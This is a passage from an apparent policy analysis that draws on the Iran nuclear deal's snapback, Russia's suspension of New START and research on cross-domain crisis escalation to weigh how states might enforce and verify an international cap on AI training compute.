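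On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites about a week later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

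The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August, seven weeks before their right to use snapback expired. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how to restart inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. The resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

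In response, Iran declared that the Cairo arrangement no longer applied, and formally ended it in November after the IAEA's board demanded more information. China and Russia called the snapback void and maintained that the whole resolution had expired on 18 October. The procedure had kept them from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make them enforce any. China had particular influence over how much the sanctions would hurt Iran because it buys most of Iran's exported oil.

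### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran struck back at targets including the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that set the terms for a new nuclear deal, as the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) reports. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, and the United States would end all its sanctions and get the UN's lifted. The two countries gave themselves 60 days, which they could extend, to negotiate the rest. Fighting resumed within two weeks of the announcement.

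The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China opposed. Iran's president said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely, since Russia and China can now use their ordinary vetoes.

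In November the United States carried out new strikes, and Trump said it did not need a deal. Iran ruled out inspections of its damaged sites until the war ended and Washington met its conditions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Rules Out UN Inspections of Damaged Nuclear Sites Until War Ends* (2026). The IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency also noticed regular traffic at the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran is thought to keep its most enriched uranium, and it probably fears that Iran is moving some of the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister called for a negotiated solution while defending Iran's right to strike American targets in the region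 (Dominican Republic Post, *Iran’s Araghchi says US war goals have failed, urges negotiated solution*, 2026).

This sequence does not prove that sanctions led to war. Israel and the United States first bombed Iran three months before the UN sanctions returned, and Israel was also in conflict with Iran over Iran's missiles and regional allies.

### Did the sanctions protect the limits?

Iran kept to the limits while it was getting most of the sanctions relief it had been promised. The threat of losing that relief probably helped, though inspections would also have exposed most breaches early, and Iran may not have wanted to build a bomb in those years. Iran complied for another year after the American withdrawal, which suggests that the hope of European trade also had some influence.

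The threat of snapback was much weaker after 2018. American sanctions had already driven away most of Iran's foreign customers and banks, so the UN sanctions could add relatively little. The Europeans also had reason to wait, because snapback would use up their main threat and might end what remained of the inspections. Iran could therefore breach the deal step by step, with no single step serious enough to justify the full penalty.

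Snapback made the limits stricter on paper, since the old UN resolutions had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but it did not restore any of them in practice. Iran stopped cooperating even on the inspections it had just discussed in Cairo. The sanctions were not solely to blame, because inspectors had already lost access to the bombed sites in June. The bombing reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium far more than sanctions did, but a year and a half later nobody outside Iran could say for certain where the uranium was.

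The record on escalation is also poor. Both sides chose replies the other could recognise, and Iran's first steps were small and announced in advance. These replies still failed to settle the dispute, and each side used its next one to put more pressure on the other.

### Who broke the deal?

Critics of the American withdrawal point out that it came before every departure in the table. Iran argued in 2025 that the Europeans had no right to use snapback because they had not kept their own promises on trade. Russia's representative called the Europeans "chronic violators" in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The Europeans replied that Iran was clearly in breach and that they had followed the procedure.

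Others blame the deal's design. FDD (2020) objected to its expiry dates, under which the UN arms embargo would lapse in 2020, missile restrictions in 2023, snapback in 2025 and many nuclear limits by 2031. On this view, Iran only had to wait, and could then legally build a large enrichment programme with the money it had earned in the meantime.

The first view fits the events of 2019 better, because the limits Iran broke still had years to run. If Iran had been waiting for them to expire, it had little reason to break them early. The second view explains more of the events of 2025. The Europeans had to use snapback by October or lose it, so they used it when the inspectors were already shut out and talks between Iran and the United States had collapsed. A proposal by Russia and China to extend the deadline by six months failed.

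The design had a more serious weakness than the expiry dates. The United States had promised only its "best efforts in good faith" to sustain the deal, and no other party could effectively penalize it for leaving. Iran's only strong reply was to break the limits that the remaining parties wanted to save.

### What carries over to AI limits

The United States and China would each have a veto on MIRI's proposed Executive Council, so either could block a penalty against itself. A rule that stopped permitted chip sales after a complaint unless both states voted to continue them could prevent this. But either state could then stop the sales with a false complaint, so it would be safer to apply the rule to a small part of the sales at first. Smaller automatic penalties would also be easier to use against breaches made in stages than one large penalty that the parties hesitate to use for five years.

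A 65-day procedure would fit within Gan's response window during the first two years of a pause if A discovered the breach early enough. It would be too slow for a race lasting only days, which Forethought fears for the later years of Plan A. The right to restore penalties should also last as long as the limit does, so that no state has to use it to meet a deadline.

The balance of power would be very different in an AI agreement between the United States and China. The United States could leave the Iran deal in 2018 without much fear of Iranian economic retaliation, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz only after a war began. China could restrict rare earth exports within weeks. The United States would therefore risk more economic harm if it abandoned an AI agreement while China was complying, but also if it punished China for a real breach.

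The two AI powers could also answer a breach in kind, whereas the six powers could not usefully have answered Iran's enrichment with their own. Iran could have diluted its uranium or shipped it abroad while inspectors watched, as it did with most of its stockpile in 2015, but a state that had trained an oversized model could hand over one copy and keep another.

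## Russia's 2023 suspension of New START

In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and gave Western support for Ukraine as a main reason. This is the clearest recent example of an outside dispute damaging an arms limit that both sides were still observing. In the Iran deal, by contrast, six powers used an outside issue, trade, to protect a limit on uranium enrichment.

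### What New START limited

The treaty took effect in February 2011 and, after one extension, ran until 5 February 2026. It set three ceilings on long-range nuclear forces. The last figures that each government declared around the time of the suspension were as follows:

| | Ceiling | United States, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
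| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Russia was one warhead below its ceiling, so even a routine change could have taken it over.

Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone, where there may be several. Each side therefore declared its totals twice a year, with the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base, and notified the other when a missile entered or left service. Each could also make 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of these, the host declared how many warheads were on each missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, so a host that lied risked being caught on the spot.

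The two sides also exchanged some telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, and met at least twice a year in a Bilateral Consultative Commission to resolve problems. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) in the American Journal of International Law.

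### From a pandemic pause to suspension

Both governments agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Biden administration broke off a separate dialogue with Moscow on nuclear stability (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). The two sides still talked about restarting inspections but could not agree on how.

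On 8 August 2022 the United States notified Russia it intended to send inspectors. Within about a day, Russia "temporarily" exempted all its facilities from inspection. It argued that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, which gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the State Department held that they were for particular problems at particular sites, and Russia had named none.

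The commission was due to discuss the matter in Egypt in late November. Russia called off the meeting four days beforehand according to the law journal, or one day beforehand according to *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023). Its Foreign Ministry blamed the "extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations". Russia then refused to set a new date, although the treaty required a meeting within 45 days.

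In its next annual report to Congress, the State Department found that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet. It thought Russia was probably still under the warhead ceiling at the end of 2022. On 8 February 2023, Russia rejected the findings and ruled out any concession until Washington gave up its "hostile policy". Putin announced the suspension in a speech on 21 February and signed it into law a week later. Only the Russian president can decide to resume participation, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin signs law suspending Russia’s participation in New START treaty* (2023).

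### Which reasons concerned the treaty

Putin complained that NATO wanted inspectors admitted to Russian bases while, in Putin's telling, its specialists helped Ukraine to attack the same bases with drones (Rev's *Putin Gives Annual Address to Russia Transcript*). A statement that the Russian Foreign Ministry issued the same day gave a longer list. The main reasons, with the American answers, were these:

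| Russia's reason | What it concerned | The American answer |
|---|---|---|
| The US had improperly removed over 100 weapons from the count, mainly 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers | The treaty | It had exhibited the converted weapons, and Russia could examine them |
| Sanctions and visa rules kept Russian inspectors away | The treaty's operation, disrupted by the war | Visas and air routes were available |
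| American missile defences were growing | A subject in the treaty's preamble but outside its ceilings | The defences were not aimed at Russia |
| Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with American help | The war, although the treaty covered the bases | The treaty let hosts keep their sites secure during inspections |
| British and French nuclear weapons also threatened Russia | Two states outside the treaty | The treaty was between two countries |
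| The West was arming Ukraine and seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" | The war | Aid to Ukraine had no bearing on the treaty's value |

Russia's complaint about converted weapons was a real treaty dispute, but Russia had been making it for years and had still agreed to extend the treaty in 2021. The attacks on its bomber bases were a more serious reason to keep foreign inspectors away, but they began in December 2022, four months after Russia had shut the inspectors out. The travel complaint came before Russia shut the inspectors out, and Russia could have pursued it at the meeting in Egypt that it cancelled.

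The conditions for resuming also suggest that the war mattered most in Russia's decision. Washington asked Russia to admit inspectors and attend the commission, both of which the treaty already required. Moscow asked for "general de-escalation", which the United States could not have supplied by changing how it carried out the treaty. This was also a poor condition for ending a reprisal, since only Russia could decide when Washington had met it.

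Putin openly linked New START to the war in Ukraine. *From New START Freeze to Reasons for Ukraine Op* (Ekimenko, 2023) quotes his speech, in which he objected that the West behaved "as if there is no connection" between the two. The U.S. State Department (2023) replied that American support for Ukraine would continue and was "irrelevant to the utility of the treaty". Heather Williams, an arms control specialist in Washington, thought Russia had tried to use New START as leverage to end that support, and had probably failed.

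Russia also made legal arguments, accusing the United States of a serious breach and claiming that circumstances had changed fundamentally since 2010. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can rely on changed circumstances only if the old ones were an essential basis for the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. The Foreign Ministry pointed to New START's preamble, which mentions mutual trust and "indivisible security". The preamble may help with the first condition but hardly with the second, because counting warheads involved the same work as before. The convention also bars a state from relying on a change that results from its own breach of an international obligation to the other party, and Russia had started the war.

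### The American reply

The United States answered in stages. On 30 March 2023, after confirming that Russia would not send its twice-yearly data, it withheld its own. It went on sending other notifications for three months after Russia had stopped, then cut those off too on 1 June, with inspector access and telemetry. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) sets out the measures. By then the two sides' positions were nearly identical:

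| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical ceilings | Promised to keep them | Kept them |
| Twice-yearly data | Stopped | Withheld, but published its totals in May |
| Notifications of changes | Stopped on 28 February | Stopped on 1 June |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas and flight clearances |
| Telemetry | Refused to agree on an exchange | Withheld |
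| Commission meetings | Refused | Offered |
| Notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

The United States retaliated in kind, withholding the same kinds of information and access as Russia. It kept the response narrow, adding no warheads and continuing to give notice of major exercises under a separate 1989 agreement. The measures, which included revoking visas and withholding databases, were easy to reverse. The United States told Russia about them in advance, called them proportionate and reversible, and offered to undo them if Russia returned to compliance.

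Russia's position was briefly less clear. On 29 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had stopped all notifications, but the next day he clarified that it would still announce missile launches. A misunderstanding on that point could have been dangerous, since these announcements are meant to keep anyone from mistaking a test for an attack.

The American reply was close to ideal by the standards Schelling and Gurantz set out for a reprisal. Moscow could see what Washington was responding to, where it would stop and how to end it. But the reply did Russia very little harm. Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since February 2020, so it lost a right it wasn't using. The United States didn't owe Russia any telemetry anyway without an agreement in the commission. Russia did lose detailed data and notifications, though the published totals reduced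 that loss.

The U.S. countermeasures did not bring Russia back into compliance. On 2 June, a State Department official said Moscow had "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. That was only a day after the second set of measures, but the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) also recorded no inspections, data, notifications or commission meetings from Russia in 2024. In December 2024, Russia repeated that it would respect the treaty's ceilings but would not discuss American doubts about whether it was doing so.

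Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the reply was also meant to deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it refused to carry out, and it did achieve this more modest aim.

The United States would have struggled to find a harsher reply to Russia's suspension. It had already imposed heavy sanctions over Ukraine, so it had fewer economic penalties left for a treaty violation. It could have deployed more warheads, but that would have ended the limits it was trying to preserve.

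### What happened to the ceilings

The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. Renewed inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it. Officials called it a serious compliance concern, though they did not judge that Russia's violations threatened American security.

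New START could not be extended again, so the two countries needed a new agreement by February 2026. On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. The restraint would be voluntary, and the offer did not restore inspections. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, Trump said in October that the offer sounded "like a good idea", but by January 2026 he was saying "If it expires, it expires" and promising a better agreement. Russia never received a formal answer.

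Russia's earlier conduct gave the treaty's opponents an argument. Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the State Department in January that Russia had "repeatedly and blatantly violated" the treaty. But the administration had other objections. In *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Liang (2026) reports that it wanted to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and address the growth of China's arsenal, so New START might well have lapsed even without the dispute over Ukraine.

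The treaty expired on 5 February. Russia said that both parties were now free to choose their next steps and that it would act responsibly (TASS). Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the old ceilings for as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, was then asked whether there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep the ceilings and said he knew of none, according to *State Department Official*. Neither side could properly check whether the other was staying within them.

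Little has changed since. In August, six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

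The tone was warmer in November, when the American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Putin, Xi and Trump then agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but they set no new limits.

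### China's suspension of talks in 2024

China has used arms control in a similar way. American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023. In July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry announced that it had suspended talks on a second round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. The State Department replied that Beijing was following Russia's lead.

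China gave up much less than Russia did, because it had accepted no ceilings or inspections and had shown little enthusiasm for the talks. But the same outside dispute could easily affect an AI agreement. Liang cites a report that in February 2026 Beijing privately warned Washington that a large arms sale to Taiwan could derail Trump's planned visit to China. At that visit, the two presidents agreed to open their AI dialogue.

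The United States has also halted arms control efforts over other disputes. President Carter asked the Senate to shelve the SALT II treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Biden administration stopped its nuclear dialogue with Moscow over Ukraine. A year later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said Washington was ready to discuss strategic arms "irrespective of anything else going on in the world". Suspending arms control talks seems to appeal to governments because it shows displeasure and does them little immediate harm.

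### Did the protest spare the ceilings?

Russia's suspension can also be seen as fairly restrained. The treaty allowed either party to withdraw at three months' notice, and the Biden administration had expected Putin to announce a withdrawal. Instead, Russia suspended verification and promised to keep to the limits. If New START had contained only limits, Russia would have had nothing else to suspend in retaliation.

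The damage was also smaller than it first appeared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the announcement mostly confirmed existing policy, since inspections had stopped long before. FAS's *The Aftermath* notes that successive State Department reports after the suspension found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. On this view, Russia could protest by suspending verification, and the United States could respond in kind, while both arsenals stayed roughly the same for the remaining three years.

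This is a good argument, but Russia may have kept to the ceilings for a different reason. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in February 2023 that both countries could roughly double their deployed strategic forces by loading every missile and bomber fully, which would leave the United States with more deployed strategic warheads than Russia. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia might add warheads faster at first. Russia still had reason to fear an American reply in kind, and Lavrov's 2026 promise explicitly depended on American restraint. If this explains Russian restraint, the ceilings survived because each side could still detect a large build-up by the other and respond in time.

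The suspension also did lasting damage by closing the commission, the only place where the two sides could have dealt with Russia's complaint about converted weapons, and by leaving any future treaty without a working inspection system to build on.

### Why monitoring is a weaker buffer for AI

Suppose A and B have agreed to cap compute, and A angers B over something unrelated to AI, such as arms sales to Taiwan. B wants to respond without starting a race. Training a model above the cap would be dangerous and expensive, while turning away A's inspectors would be cheap and easy to reverse. B would probably turn away the inspectors, much as Russia did.

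A would lose more than the United States lost in 2023. Missiles and submarines last for decades, so Russia's September 2022 declaration was still a useful guide to its forces in 2024. But a data centre can switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run in an afternoon, so A can learn very little from last month's logs about what the chips are doing today.

Small violations also matter more under AI limits than under New START. Twenty extra warheads would have put Russia about 1% over its ceiling and barely affected the nuclear balance, but one hidden training run could be decisive.

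Gan's numbers allow a rough estimate of the effect on deterrence. Early in the pause, a 32% chance of timely discovery was just enough to deter B. If the loss of inspectors doubled the average time to expose a breach, from 31 months to 62, that chance would fall to about 18%. B's expected payoff would then be about 2.8 from a breach, compared with 2.5 from keeping the agreement. The protest could therefore make a breach worthwhile for B, even if B never meant it as a step towards one.

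A would also struggle to tell whether a protest was genuine or a cover for cheating. A state planning a secret training run would benefit from waiting for an unrelated dispute, which would give it an innocent-looking reason to close its data centres to inspectors. A might have only months to decide how worried to be, whereas the United States could watch Russia for two years.

If A copied the American reply of 2023 and shut out B's inspectors in return, B could no longer confirm that A was under the cap, and each would have grounds to suspect the other of racing. A would do better to keep its sites open and reduce chip deliveries until inspections resumed. If A withheld some information, it could still publish its totals, as the United States did in May 2023.

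An agreement could also make monitoring harder to suspend. Russia's first argument for refusing inspections concerned visas and flights, so the parties could exempt inspectors from all travel sanctions or station them permanently at large data centres. They could also rule out suspension over unrelated disputes, though Russia suspended New START even though the treaty had no suspension clause. The launch notices probably survived because they came under a separate agreement and because both countries needed them for their own safety. Channels for reporting AI accidents might last for the same reasons, but Russia and the United States did not need the inspections for their safety in the same way, and A and B may not need theirs either.

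Plan A's codes offer a stronger safeguard. If A stopped sending the codes that keep B's new chips running whenever B's logs stopped arriving, B could not cut off monitoring for long without losing the use of those chips. But a dispute over Taiwan could then shut down much of B's economy, and B might do the same to A's.

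## What crises, war games and surveys show about crossing domains

The United States answered Russia's suspension of New START by withholding the same kinds of information, and the dispute didn't spread beyond the treaty. A single case can't show whether a reply in another domain would have led to a worse outcome. Researchers have looked for patterns in past crises, surveys and war games, but they mostly studied armed attacks and cyberattacks, so their findings apply to A and B only indirectly.

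### Korea, Cuba and Stuxnet

*Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* compares the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. In these cases the United States generally stayed in the domain where the crisis began and expanded into others only later. It was usually cautious when it did so, and tried to escalate in ways that would not provoke retaliation. Vince (2015), in *Cross-Domain Deterrence Seminar Summary Notes*, reports a similar view from a seminar at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The notes add that some adversaries may have seen a change of domain as escalation, whatever the United States intended.

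Of the three, the Cuban crisis of 1962 most resembles a breach of an AI limit. The Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles on the island. The missiles had killed nobody, but they would strengthen the Soviet position once operational. American spy planes found them before all of them were ready to fire. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the sites. Kennedy instead ordered the navy to stop further deliveries, while American forces prepared an air campaign and went on higher nuclear alert. The Soviet Union removed the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

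The blockade was a cross-domain reply, milder than bombing. It helped restore the earlier position, whereas A could not do the same once B had a finished model. But Kennedy combined the blockade with a threat of air strikes and a concession, so nobody knows whether it would have worked alone. It was also dangerous. Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba, and American ships dropped practice depth charges on a submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

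Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. According to Vince, it was meant to delay Iran's programme, and the delay gave sanctions more time to work. Iran then stepped up its own cyberattacks. In 2012, attackers whom American officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco and disrupted the websites of American banks. Iran could not have retaliated by sabotaging American centrifuges on any useful scale, but it could retaliate in the same domain, with cyberattacks. If A sabotaged B's data centres, B could do the same.

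Three famous cases involving one country are weak evidence of how often a change of domain makes a crisis worse. To estimate that, researchers need to study many more crises, including forgotten ones.

### Gannon's 412 crises

*One if by Land, and Two if by Sea* (Gannon 2022) records the domains in which states took military action during 412 international crises between 1918 and 2015. Conflict across domains was the most common form, and it was about as common in earlier decades as it is now. Cross-domain crises were less violent than crises in which the two sides used similar means, and lasted no longer. Gannon concludes that the evidence does not support fears about cross-domain escalation.

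This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that changing domains is dangerous in itself. But Gannon counts only military domains, so a crisis in which one side sent tanks and the other sent ships would be cross-domain, while a tariff would not count as a domain. Gannon also compares whole crises, which does not isolate what one state did after a particular reply by the other.

### Moving to a more violent domain or a less violent one

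The term "cross-domain" covers both answering an air raid with sanctions and answering a cyberattack with missiles. An average over both could look reassuring even if answering cyberattacks with missiles were very dangerous.

In *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Mallory distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Vertical escalation makes a conflict more violent, lateral escalation takes it into another domain, and horizontal escalation brings in new countries or regions. One reply can do several of these at once. Mallory sketches a nine-step path from an online trolling campaign to the use of nuclear weapons, in which most of the steps that increase the violence also change the domain.

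A's possible replies to an oversized training run differ in the same way:

| A's reply | Does the domain change? | Does violence increase? |
|---|---|---|
| Matched training run | No | No |
| Sanctions, tariffs or a chip ban | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack on a data centre | Yes | Somewhat, usually without deaths |
| Missile strike on a data centre | Yes | Greatly |

In June 2019 the United States de-escalated by switching domains. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved air strikes but called them off, saying that they might kill 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. American forces carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. Healey and Jervis (2020) call this use of cyber operations a pressure release, because it lets leaders act without killing anyone. They expect it to work in fairly calm periods but warn that the effect can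 change quickly when relations worsen. The cyberattack avoided an immediate exchange of strikes, but the confrontation continued, and in January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

A training run is not violent, so A cannot respond to a breach of an AI limit by moving to a less violent domain. It can respond nonviolently, with a matched run or a tariff, or it can move to a more violent domain. Evidence that states calm crises by moving to less violent domains therefore supports A's choice of sanctions over missiles, but it doesn't show that sanctions calm a crisis better than a matched run does.

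### How selection can mislead

States choose a reply partly by how dangerous the crisis already is. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare this with a duel. Duellists who choose pistols must be deadly serious, while those who choose rapiers may agree to stop at first blood. If rapier duels kill fewer people, that is partly because the duellists who choose rapiers are less intent on killing.

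A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 mild crises, of which 10% turn violent whatever the reply, and 100 dangerous ones, of which 50% do. States reply in another domain in 80 of the mild crises but in only 30 of the dangerous ones:

| | Mild crises | Dangerous crises | Share that turn violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in another domain | 8 of 80 turn violent | 15 of 30 turn violent | 21% |
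| Reply in the same domain | 2 of 20 turn violent | 35 of 70 turn violent | 41% |

Cross-domain replies seem to halve the risk, although in this example they have no effect on it.

There could also be a bias in the opposite direction. If states start in one domain and add others as a crisis gets worse, as the United States did in the cases above, cross-domain crises should look more violent than they otherwise would. Gannon still found less violence in them, which makes the result somewhat stronger. But we can't tell from the totals which bias was larger.

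Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Shadow of Deterrence* that a state may also limit its aggression because it believes its opponent would escalate in response to anything worse. A dispute might then go no further than sanctions because of the military threat behind them, and a state without that threat could not count on the same result.

In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to cause and effect by following 475 crises step by step. Human coders and a language model sorted the events in each crisis narrative into about 140 types, and a statistical model then predicted how many steps remained. Ultimatums and broken-off talks tended to come before longer crises. Mediation and unconditional offers tended to come near the end. Battles did too, probably because fighting shows who is likely to win.

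A short crisis is therefore not always peaceful, and mediators may step in when a dispute is already fading. Douglass and colleagues stress that they found only correlations, and they did not compare replies by domain. Still, the result on broken-off talks gives a state some reason for caution if it plans to answer a breach by suspending its AI dialogue.

### Same damage, different weapon

An experiment can avoid the selection problem because the researcher randomly assigns the attack each person reads about. In Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe a survey of almost 1,100 Americans recruited online. Each read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, with more or less serious effects. Schneider's *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* lists nine scenarios for an attack on a power plant, which combine the three types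 of attack with economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout.

When the attack killed thousands of people, support for air strikes in response was as follows:

| Means of attack | Support for retaliatory air strikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42% |
| Conventional | 55% |
| Nuclear | 62% |

An air strike in response to a cyberattack is a move to a more violent domain. In response to a conventional attack it is roughly a reply in kind, and in response to a nuclear attack it is a step down. Support for an air strike rose in that order, even though the number of deaths was similar. In a 2019 article, Kreps and Schneider called such barriers between domains "firebreaks", after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading.

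If the respondents were split evenly across the nine scenarios, only about 120 people read each one, so each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. Kreps and Schneider acknowledge that respondents may also have struggled to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. The results are therefore better evidence of a general reluctance than of its exact size.

Other surveys have found a similar order. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats*, 85% of Americans supported sanctions against countries that launch cyberattacks, 59% supported cyberattacks on those countries' government computers and 41% supported air strikes on their armed forces. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans favoured answering cyberattacks in kind but accepted harsher retaliation as deaths and economic damage rose. In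 a more recent experiment, summarised in the Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, respondents preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes even when both would kill the same number of people and were equally likely to succeed.

A's government would therefore probably find more public support for disabling B's data centres with a cyberattack than with missiles, and still more for imposing sanctions. B can read the same polls, so it has more reason to doubt a threat of missile strikes than a threat of sanctions, at least if A's leaders depend on public opinion.

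These surveys asked people how their own country should respond to an attack. They did not ask how the attacker would respond to retaliation, which is what A most needs to know before imposing a tariff on B.

### Attacks that the attacker denies

In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) ran survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy. They compared open attacks with attacks that a state could deny because it had used cyber means or an armed proxy. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate in reply to the deniable attacks, but they chose less intense replies.

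These results are consistent if escalation means doing more than the other side has just done. On a ladder of ten steps, a state that answers a step-two attack at step four has escalated, while one that answers a step-eight attack at step seven has not, even though the second exchange is far more violent. Sukin and Hedgecock expect states to be bolder on the low steps because mistakes there have milder consequences.

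B might well deny a secret training run, and A might then choose a reply somewhat harsher than the breach but still mild by military standards, such as broad sanctions. But the experiment covers only one decision. If B also responded slightly more harshly than A had, and A did the same again, these small steps could add up to a large escalation.

B may deny training the model even when A knows that it did, or A may have only ambiguous intelligence. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans were less willing to retaliate when they were less certain who was responsible. But they gave the benefit of the doubt less often to rivals than to allies. A weak accusation against China might therefore win more support in the United States than the evidence justified, and inspectors' reports would help restrain A as well as expose B.

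### War games and messages that nobody understands

War games can show more of an exchange than surveys can, because players in a crisis react to one another. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports on a game in which players acting as leaders in Beijing preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically rather than launch offensive cyber operations. In a related survey of 800 people, about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% chose an offensive escalation. Kreps and Schneider likewise report that American decision-makers in crisis games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with military force.

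A reply that the target ignores doesn't escalate the crisis, but it may not deter anyone either. Schneider found no evidence from war games that cyber operations work as signals. Players had trouble connecting an operation with its effect, and a cyberattack could look like cheap talk, a message too easy to send to be convincing. Schneider concludes that cyber operations are a poor way to deter actions in other domains. If A secretly crashed B's training run, A could make the connection clear by announcing what it had done, but that would help B repair the weakness and give B a clearer reason to retaliate.

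Restraint may also disappear when a player expects a cyberattack to be decisive. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a game with 580 players in which a cyber weapon could affect nuclear command systems. Players who were overconfident in their cyber weapon planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. They posed a greater danger than players who feared for their own systems, who did not rush to use nuclear weapons. A state that was sure it could shut down its rival's AI programme with one command might be similarly tempted to escalate.

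Experts disagree about how reassuring this evidence is. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield (2020)* notes that observational studies, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, and that scholars mostly attribute this to the attacks' limited damage. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no two nuclear-armed equals have yet used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and finds no basis in the research for confidence that such operations would be harmless in one. This caution seems right for an attack on data centres, which would aim to do far more damage than most cyberattacks have done.

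### Sanctions and indictments after cyberattacks

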